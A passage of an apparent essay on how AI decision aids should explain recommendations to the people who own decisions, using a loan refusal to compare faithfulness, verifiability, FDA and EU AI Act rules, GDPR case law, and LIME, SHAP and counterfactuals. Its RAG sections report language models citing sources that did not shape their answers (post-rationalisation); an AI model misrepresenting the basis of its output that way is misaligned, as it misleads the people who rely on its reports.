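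People expect a judgment to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the firing of the judge's neurons. Górski thinks that technical methods of explaining AI often provide the equivalent of that neural description. They produce numbers that help developers find faults but give a customer nothing to act on. He calls such explanations, on their own, a "regulatory fiction".

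His comparison with expert witnesses is closer to the loan officer's position. A Polish court rarely departs from an expert's opinion, but it can't justify its ruling just by saying that an expert decided the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that uses a credit score, so the officer would have to explain the refusal using the facts of the man's case and the rules that apply to it.

An intelligible decision path gives the applicant only part of what they need. It can show that the aid recommended refusal because of a high debt ratio and a missed payment, but it can't show that 40% is a reasonable limit for the debt ratio or that the bank may lawfully apply it.

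But Górski is concerned with the consumer, who asks for reasons after the decision. Before the decision, a justification can mislead the officer, because a respectable one is available whichever rule the aid followed. If she reads a well-argued case for refusal based on the 52%, she has little reason to look at the missed payment. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. This might serve applicants well, but a fluent argument on the officer's screen would make her more likely to be misled.

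Górski wants the right to an explanation to cover a legal justification as well as a technical account, although his title suggests he wants to do away with explanations. The officer should see the technical account, in this case the decision path, while she is deciding whether to accept the recommendation, and write the legal justification after she has decided.

### Whether the path must be the one the model took

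Not everyone accepts that the owner needs a faithful path. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. In their maze example, an AI system reports that there is a way through and draws the route. A person can follow the line and see that it never crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. The drawing would be just as useful even if the system had found the route by luck.

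A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and accurately highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Someone who reads only those phrases may well agree with the wrong classification.

Fok and Weld also looked through earlier experiments for cases in which a person using an AI system did better than either would alone. Of the 29 comparisons they list, five clearly show this, and these are also the only five in which they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. One of the other 24 comparisons used a lending task. The pattern is striking, but it would be more convincing if researchers had classified the explanations before running the experiments, rather than after the results were published.

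People seem to want to be able to check an AI system's answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly rated these as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed poor.

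The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from those that make it look more authoritative. In an experiment it describes, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance.

Verification works well when the owner can confirm the answer. If the officer only wants to know whether the man's debts exceed the limit, she can divide his repayments by his income, and it doesn't matter how the aid reached its answer. The radiologists in the Swedish trial could similarly check a circled mass by looking at it, although they still needed further tests to confirm a cancer.

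Fok and Weld acknowledge that two loan applicants with identical files can differ in whether they repay, and no explanation would let a loan officer verify a prediction about either of them. They also say that an explanation sometimes exposes a fatal flaw, as when an aid bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. They expect this to help only rarely, because aids often make mistakes for credible reasons and a recommendation made for a bad reason may still be correct.

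The man might still default on the loan even though the missed payment was the bank's fault. But the officer would want to know that the recommendation depended on that payment, so that she could stop treating the recommended refusal as evidence against him and judge the rest of the file herself. She needs to see the path the aid actually took, because a different path that left out the payment would not help her, however easy it was to check.

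Fok and Weld limit their claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an aid over time. Few decision owners make isolated decisions. An officer who handles hundreds of files will form expectations about the aid from the explanations she sees. She needs those explanations to be faithful so that she can find the aid's bad reasons, and she needs sources to find false facts. If she can confirm an answer directly, as in the maze example, she does not need an intelligible path.

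### Three hard cases

Suppose the bank gives the officer all the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. No disclosure could be more faithful, but Fok and Weld use the weights of a large linear model as an example of a faithful explanation that nobody could use for checking. Górski thinks that even the source code and training data would give a customer nothing to act on. With thousands of weights, the officer would lack the training and time to interpret them, and she would have to work out the pivotal conditions herself.

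Even when a model has few weights, an officer who sees only the weights may not know what rule it follows. Suppose an aid gives one point for a debt ratio above 40% and one point for a missed payment. If it refuses at two points, an applicant is refused only for having both problems, but if it refuses at one point, either is enough. The weights are the same in both cases. If the bank also discloses the threshold, the officer can read the whole model in a few seconds and see what would change the result. Disclosure can therefore work for a very small model, provided that it includes everything the result depends on.

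The problem is harder to spot when an aid cites a sound guideline for a recommendation it reached in some other way. Suppose the screen cites the bank's real guideline that officers normally refuse applicants whose debt ratio is above 40%, and the guideline applies to the applicant. But the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern in past data that often goes with the right answer without being a reason for it. Most past applications from his branch were refused, so the aid now recommends refusing almost everyone who applies there.

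*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in language models that retrieve documents and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this and then cite any document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

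Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on small open models with an added control. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. The second time, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, to which the four words had been added. About one citation in seven moved this way on questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

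The harm from such a citation depends on what the officer does with it. If she reads the guideline, compares 52% with 40% and finds no grounds for an exception, she can refuse the loan for a good reason of her own. Fok and Weld's argument holds in that case. But if she tells the man to pay off some debt and apply again, the aid will recommend refusal again because he is still at the same branch. It will also recommend refusing applicants there who have very little debt, and an officer who trusts the citations may never notice the pattern. She can check the guideline, but the path is unfaithful and leaves out the pivotal condition.

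The original loan case raises the opposite problem. Suppose the aid follows rule A, and the screen shows the debt ratio, the missed payment with its date and account, the rule and the result. The path is faithful and every step follows, but it starts from a false record. The officer can understand the path, but the recommendation is still wrong. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, and Wallat and colleagues note that a model can correctly cite a document that contains false information.

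VERDICT has a related weakness, because a language model translates the text of the patient's record into formal logic and may make mistakes. A solver, a program that applies formal logic, guarantees only that the decision follows from that translation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* acknowledges this and relies on readers to trace errors back to the text.

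The definition should not require true inputs, because no explanation can guarantee them. But the bank can give the officer a fair chance of noticing a false one. A link from the missed payment to the bank's own ledger would not be enough, because the ledger contains the same error, and seeing it there might make her trust the record more. She needs a source unaffected by the error, such as the payment system's fault log or a statement from the account the man was paying from. The bank knows where each of the aid's inputs comes from, so it can choose these independent sources in advance. If it has none for an input, the screen should show that nobody has confirmed the entry.

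## What the law requires the owner to be shown

Few laws require an organisation to show the owner any of this. Most rules on explanation protect the person affected by the decision, and they help the owner only because someone has to supply the explanation. The clearest exception is a US rule on medical software, which depends on what a doctor can check before deciding. The European Union's AI Act includes duties towards people who oversee AI systems, but they don't apply yet.

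### The FDA's test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Finally, its maker must intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

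The statute doesn't spell out what she has to see. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, recommends that makers disclose:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- the method behind it, such as a statistical model or the views of an expert panel, in plain language
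- the data behind it, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether they represent her own patients
- the results of the studies that validated it, including any groups for whom its performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the patient in question and what remains unknown, such as missing or corrupted values

Everything except the facts about the patient can go in the labelling, because it is the same for every case. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching details in the record to the criteria in a guideline. Makers should provide this background even if the software is complex or proprietary. To avoid overloading the doctor, they should put the most important information first and make the rest available to anyone who wants it.

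One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding the fourth criterion is. A program reads a patient's record, including the findings of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell which details the program took from the record, how the training cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density, or which variables most influenced the recommendations. It fails even though the developers report how well it performed, the labelling states its purpose, users and patients, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies behind it.

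For exempt software, a doctor should see the results on past cases as well as the rest of the list, so the FDA rejects the view that accuracy is enough. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor which of the patient's details it used, but it doesn't qualify for the exemption because she can't read the full studies or see which ones best match her patient. A similar program for chemotherapy qualifies because it identifies the full reports and points out the closest matches.

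The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions no matter how much the software discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same program if the prediction were for the next 24 hours.

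The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or miss something because no alert appeared. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls this point controversial. Doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and the FDA's only citation for the bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. That evidence does look weak, but the argument about time doesn't depend on it, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't check a clinical study even if she is unbiased.

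Software that fails the test is a device and comes under the FDA's oversight. Failing doesn't make it illegal or bad. The Swedish breast-screening system would be a device in the US because it analyses images, however well it explained its recommendations. In effect, the law requires either that a doctor can check the recommendation or that the FDA oversees the software. This seems a sensible trade, but it gives doctors no right to an explanation, because a maker who would rather not disclose the basis of a recommendation can accept regulation instead.

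The FDA's guidance isn't binding. "Should" marks a recommendation, and makers can use another approach that allows independent review. The statute is binding, but it concerns what the maker intends, and a maker can sincerely intend a review that busy doctors never carry out. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their software is usable enough to meet the criterion, but it doesn't ask for evidence that doctors catch more mistakes.

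The list also leaves out pivotal conditions. If a similar rule covered lending, a bank might try to satisfy it by naming the debt ratio and the missed payment as the key variables. That wouldn't tell the loan officer whether the aid followed rule A or rule B. The bank would do better to show her how the aid applied its logic to this applicant.

Pivotal conditions matter more now that the FDA has relaxed its reading of the third criterion. Cooley explains that under the 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor who sees only one option has no alternatives to compare it with, so she has to learn from the explanation what would have led to a different recommendation.

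### What the AI Act requires for overseers

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example, so the loan aid would be high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys its aid is a deployer, and one that builds its own is normally also the provider.

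Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system can't explain individual outputs could therefore argue that it has nothing to describe.

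The main provision for the owner is Article 14, on human oversight. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on
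- (c) correctly interpret its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Point (a) should help the loan officer, because the aid has no input for why a payment was missed and she needs to know about that limitation. Point (e) is less useful to her than to someone overseeing a process that runs by itself, because the aid already has to wait for her decision.

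Whether she must be able to tell rule A from rule B depends on point (c). On a narrow reading, she interprets the output correctly if she knows it is a recommendation based on the applicant's record, not a finding that he will default. On a broader reading, she must also know what the refusal depends on. The broader reading seems better because of point (d), since she can override the aid without knowing the rule but can't tell when she should. A provider would reply that the Act mentions only the tools "available" and that all its requirements here are subject to what is proportionate. No court can settle this until the duty applies.

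Point (b) of the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and someone who knows about a bias may still have it. The FDA goes further and treats automation bias as a reason to refuse an exemption to software used for urgent decisions.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the conditions for being a decision owner, though an organisation could meet them only on paper. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to comply, or who the person in the loop is. She also mentions that several contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its model's answers reportedly lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They weren't decision owners, but a loan officer with too many files might be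 tempted to rely on AI in the same way.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 entitles the officer to demand an explanation of a particular recommendation. The applicant will have a right to an explanation under Article 86. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), this right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must then explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank can describe the aid's role truthfully only if it knows what the officer did with the recommendation. The aid played a small role if she would have refused the loan anyway, but it effectively determined the outcome if she never opened the file. The bank therefore has to ask her or keep a record of her reasons.

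### The postponed dates and the missing guidance

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for complying were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

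The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the duties on providers and deployers, so the postponement may not cover it directly. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Act covers high-risk systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a bank installs its aid in the summer of 2027 and makes no significant design changes, its loan officers might not benefit from Article 14 for years. This seems a serious gap, because an old, unchanged model is unlikely to need less oversight than a newer one.

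Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system's classification depends on what the provider intends it to be used for, even if a person makes the final decision. A provider therefore can't make a credit-scoring system low-risk by requiring somebody to approve each result.

The person's role can matter in a narrower way, by helping to show that a system is exempt. A system may be exempt if it performs only a small procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already completed. But a system that profiles people can't use this exemption, and an aid that assesses a man's ability to repay almost certainly profiles him. Dividing the work among AI agents doesn't make the aid exempt either. If one agent collects his payslips, another calculates the debt ratio and a third drafts the recommendation,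 the European Commission would treat them as a single system.

These guidelines are still a draft, and the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments, with formal adoption to follow. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption, although the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines before the rules take effect.

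No guidance on Article 14 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and the European Commission promises others on how to meet the requirements. The final guidelines it adopted in July 2026 cover a different article, which among other things requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

In November it also published a draft questionnaire for organisations that must assess how their use of a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. From 2 December 2027, these organisations will have to complete the assessment before they start using the system, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Banks that score consumers' credit are among them, and they will have to describe their human oversight. This could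 lead a bank to consider what its officers see, but it doesn't set a standard for that.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The loan officer's presence seems at first to take her case outside this rule. A bank might therefore avoid the GDPR's duty to explain by adding a person to the process, though this would gain it nothing under the AI Act.

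The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives the score a determining role, as SmarterArticles recounts. Otherwise a refused applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not count as having made the decision.

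The case was about an outside agency, but the reasoning would probably apply to a bank whose officers nearly always follow its own aid. Such a bank could either accept that the aid decides and give applicants the explanation that the GDPR requires, or make sure that its officers really judge each case, which they can hardly do without knowing what the recommendation is based on. The bank might be tempted to have officers type a sentence of agreement in every file so that they appear to judge, so a regulator would have to look at how often they disagree with the aid, and why.

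In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, explains that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" and that the customer must be able to understand which of her data were used and how.

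According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), the customer must receive an explanation concise and intelligible enough to let them contest the decision. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, even if accurate. The Court's position is much the same as Miller's view that a complete record is not by itself an explanation.

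An explanation that is easy to understand but false wouldn't satisfy the Court either. In this case, it was in question whether the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer matched the one it had calculated. A&O Shearman report that the company had to explain how it obtained the actual result. That is close to a requirement of faithfulness, though the Court doesn't use the word or say how to test for it.

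The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which in effect shows her the pivotal conditions. Software can search for such changes even in a model nobody can read. For the man who wants a loan, the explanation might be "Without the missed payment, the aid would have recommended approval", which is true under rule A and false under rule B. The Court didn't require this kind of explanation, so a company could try to meet the standard in another way.

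Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court decided that a company can't simply refuse on this ground. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

If a bank can tell the applicant what would have changed the recommendation, it can also tell the loan officer before she decides, at almost no extra cost. But the judgment doesn't require this. A separate department could produce the explanation three weeks after the refusal, and the officer might never see it. The applicant would then learn which condition was decisive only after losing the loan, although the officer could have corrected it in time.

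### Consumer loans in the EU

The new Consumer Credit Directive comes closer to the officer's situation. According to SmarterArticles, its Article 18(8) applies when a consumer's creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, so it covers loans that a person decides on with the help of an aid. Górski also noticed this difference from the GDPR. The provisions apply from 20 November 2026. Consumers rely on the national laws that implement the directive, which EU countries were supposed to have in place a year earlier.

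The consumer can ask for a person at the lender to intervene and can give their point of view. They can also ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision.

If the man uses these rights to tell the bank that its own payment system caused the missed payment, whether this makes a difference depends on which rule the aid followed. An employee who reviews his case without knowing that rule can't explain how the processing affected the decision. Lenders will therefore find it hard to honour the consumer's rights under the directive unless someone on their staff understands the recommendation. That person need not be the officer who made the original decision, but it would be odd to inform only the employee who handles complaints.

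### Notices of refusal in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the necessary score or didn't meet its internal standards.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, these reasons must relate to the factors actually scored if the lender used a scoring system, or to the factors the reviewer actually considered if a person judged the application. A loan officer who adopts an aid's recommendation therefore can't honestly give reasons she thought of later. She or the bank has to know which factors the aid used.

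But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the loan case, a notice giving the debt ratio and the missed payment as the two principal reasons would read the same under rule A and rule B, so the man wouldn't learn whether disputing the missed payment could get him the loan. The officer could also approve a correct notice without knowing this. The Court of Justice's suggestion of a counterfactual is clearly better on this point.

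The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the CFPB's position was that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by claiming that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to tick the nearest reason on its sample forms' checklist of common reasons if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

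Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn with it. Lenders still have the same duties under the Act and Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for opaque models. The National Consumer Law Center, a group that supports consumers' lawyers, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). A judge may still find the CFPB's old reasoning persuasive, but the agency is now probably less likely to act against a lender that ignores it.

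The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who is owed the explanation | What it must enable | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Health professionals who use exempt software | Reviewing the basis of a recommendation independently | Yes, as a condition of the exemption; the guidance on it isn't binding |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Deployers and the people they assign to oversee the system | Understanding its limits, interpreting its output and overriding it | No; from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
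| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected persons | Understanding the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably of little effect before 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR | People subject to solely automated decisions, including scores that play a determining role | Understanding how the company used their data, and contesting the result | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Understanding the assessment, responding to it and requesting a review | Yes, since 20 November 2026, through national laws |
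| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refused credit applicants in the US | Knowing the principal reasons for the refusal | Yes, but without the CFPB's circulars on AI |

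## Explanations computed after the output

A lender must know the real reasons for a refusal before it can give them to the applicant, and they are hard to find when nobody can interpret the model. The usual solution is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method probes the model after the aid has produced its output, often by running the model on altered versions of the case and recording how the output changes.

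LIME and SHAP give each fact about the case a number, called a feature attribution, for its contribution to the output. Saliency maps do something similar for the parts of an image. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the case that would have led to a different output. Whichever method is used, the loan officer mainly needs to learn whether the recommendation would change if she corrected the missed payment.

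### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single output of a complicated model by fitting a much simpler model around it. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of components that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing components at random.
3. Run the complicated model on every copy and record its outputs.
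4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few components. The weights are the explanation.

LIME relies on the fact that even a very irregular function can be almost straight over a short distance. To test the method, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that people could read, each using at most ten features for any one prediction. LIME found more than 90% of the features these models used.

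LIME can also expose a bad model. One classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and classified about 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The classifier's accuracy was only 57% on a new set of websites about the two subjects.

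"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. The simple model can only use the components it is given, so removing patches from a photograph can't explain why a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". And if the complicated model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it well. The paper suggests measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user.

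The loan aid's output changes abruptly in this way. The man's file has only four possible versions: with both problems, with only the high debt ratio, with only the missed payment, and with neither. If refusal is coded as 1 and approval as 0, the weights for the two facts depend on how much each version counts in the fit.

| How much each version counts | Weights under rule A | Weights under rule B |
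|---|---|---|
| All four count equally | 1/2 for each fact | 1/2 for each fact |
| Half as much for every problem removed | 2/3 for each fact | 1/3 for each fact |
| The version with neither problem doesn't count | 1 for each fact | 0 for each fact |

The officer would see only one pair of numbers. A pair of 1/2 and 1/2 would fit either rule. If both numbers were 0, she might conclude that neither fact mattered, when in fact each was enough for a refusal, so removing only one would not have changed the outcome. The simple model also contains a constant that would let her tell the rules apart in all three rows, but a screen that lists only the weights omits it.

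### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to avoid arbitrary choices of this kind. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it. Here the players are the facts about the case and the payoff is the model's output. For a case with n facts, the share of fact i is:

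φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out fact i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the facts in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in expected output from adding fact i. The fraction in front weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the facts could be added.

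Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula assigns shares that meet three conditions. The shares and a starting value must add up to the model's output. A fact that is absent must get no share. If the model changes so that a fact makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other facts are, that fact's share must not fall. Calculating the shares exactly requires every combination of facts, which is more than a million for twenty facts, so in practice software estimates them from a sample of combinations.

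With two facts, there are only two orders to average. Suppose the starting point is a file with neither problem, which both rules approve.

| Order in which the facts arrive | Rule A: debt ratio | Rule A: missed payment | Rule B: debt ratio | Rule B: missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, then missed payment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment, then debt ratio | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

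The refusal is caused by whichever fact arrives second under rule A, and by whichever arrives first under rule B. The averages are identical, so the officer can't tell from them whether correcting the record would change the result. A better estimate wouldn't help, because these values are exact. The shares must add up to 1, and the two facts are interchangeable under both rules, so any division that treats them equally gives each half.

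The values do change if the starting point is the average applicant, which is how Lundberg and Lee define it. Suppose a fifth of applicants are above the debt limit and a tenth have a missed payment, independently of each other. Under rule A, the debt ratio's share is then 0.44 and the missed payment's is 0.54. Under rule B, each share is 0.36. But the shares differ between the rules because rule B refuses 28% of all applicants and rule A only 2%. An officer would need those percentages to make much sense of 0.44, and could work out the rule from them without any attribution.

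SHAP is much easier to interpret when the model is a weighted sum, because the effect of changing one fact doesn't depend on the others. If the facts are also independent, each fact's share is its weight multiplied by how far the applicant's value is from the average. The loan case is hard because the effect of the missed payment depends on the debt ratio.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing a change that would have led to a different one. In their example, a loan applicant earning £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. They proposed this partly because they doubted that people without training could use local approximations like LIME's. They wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand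 a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that companies could give explanations of this kind.

To find a counterfactual, software searches for an altered case x′ that gives the desired output y′ but stays as close as possible to the real case x. It does this by minimising:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d measures the distance between the two cases. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one.

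The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a plain distance formula produced an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so the formula treated a large change in them as small. When they scaled each change by how much that input usually varies, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

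In the loan case, counterfactuals can distinguish rule A from rule B, which the attributions could not. Either change is enough for approval under rule A, but rule B requires both. An officer who sees the complete list of counterfactuals therefore knows whether correcting the record will help.

But the officer may not see the complete list. If removing either problem counts as one change, rule A has two equally small counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to show. If the distance formula uses the debt ratio itself, whoever writes it has to decide whether 12 percentage points of debt count as more or less than one missed payment, and there is no correct answer. Suppose the screen shows only "With a debt ratio of 40% or less, the aid would have recommended approval". This is true under rule A, but it suggests that the debts are the only problem, so she might send the man away to pay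 them off while the bank's own mistake stays on his record.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, worry that organisations will make this choice in their own interest. They call picking whichever true counterfactual suits the decision-maker "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. In one of their examples, a rejected job applicant would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. Tests of one fact at a time would miss this discrimination, just as they would find nothing under rule B. Showing every counterfactual is not always practical, because even ten yes-or-no facts give 1,023 combinations to test.

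Their solution is to let people ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They accept that the number of questions would need a limit, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

Huang and Grote discuss fully automated decisions, but their proposal seems to suit a decision owner even better. The bank has less reason to limit the loan officer's questions, because she works for it. She also knows which fact is suspect and can test it first.

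### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part affected the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. One refinement, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image.

LIME can produce a similar picture by greying out patches of the image and running the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to an image network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the patches that counted most towards "electric guitar" showed the fretboard. They also deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME highlighted the snow, and after seeing this, the number of graduate students who trusted the classifier fell from 10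 of 27 to 3.

These maps are useful for showing that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image. They are less useful when the part is right because, like the marks in the Swedish breast-screening trial, they don't show what the model responded to there. A doctor may think of the most sensible reason herself and assume that the model used it.

The gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes. For the loan aid, the gradient for the debt ratio would be zero under both rules, because lowering the ratio from 52% to 51% changes neither rule's output.

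Counterfactuals have a different problem with images. Wachter and colleagues point out that changes barely visible to a person can make a network put a picture in an entirely different class. A doctor learns nothing from an altered scan that looks identical to the original. They conclude that counterfactuals won't be reliable for images until researchers can better describe what a realistic image is.

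### When the methods disagree

Different explanation methods may give an owner conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often run into such conflicts. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against.

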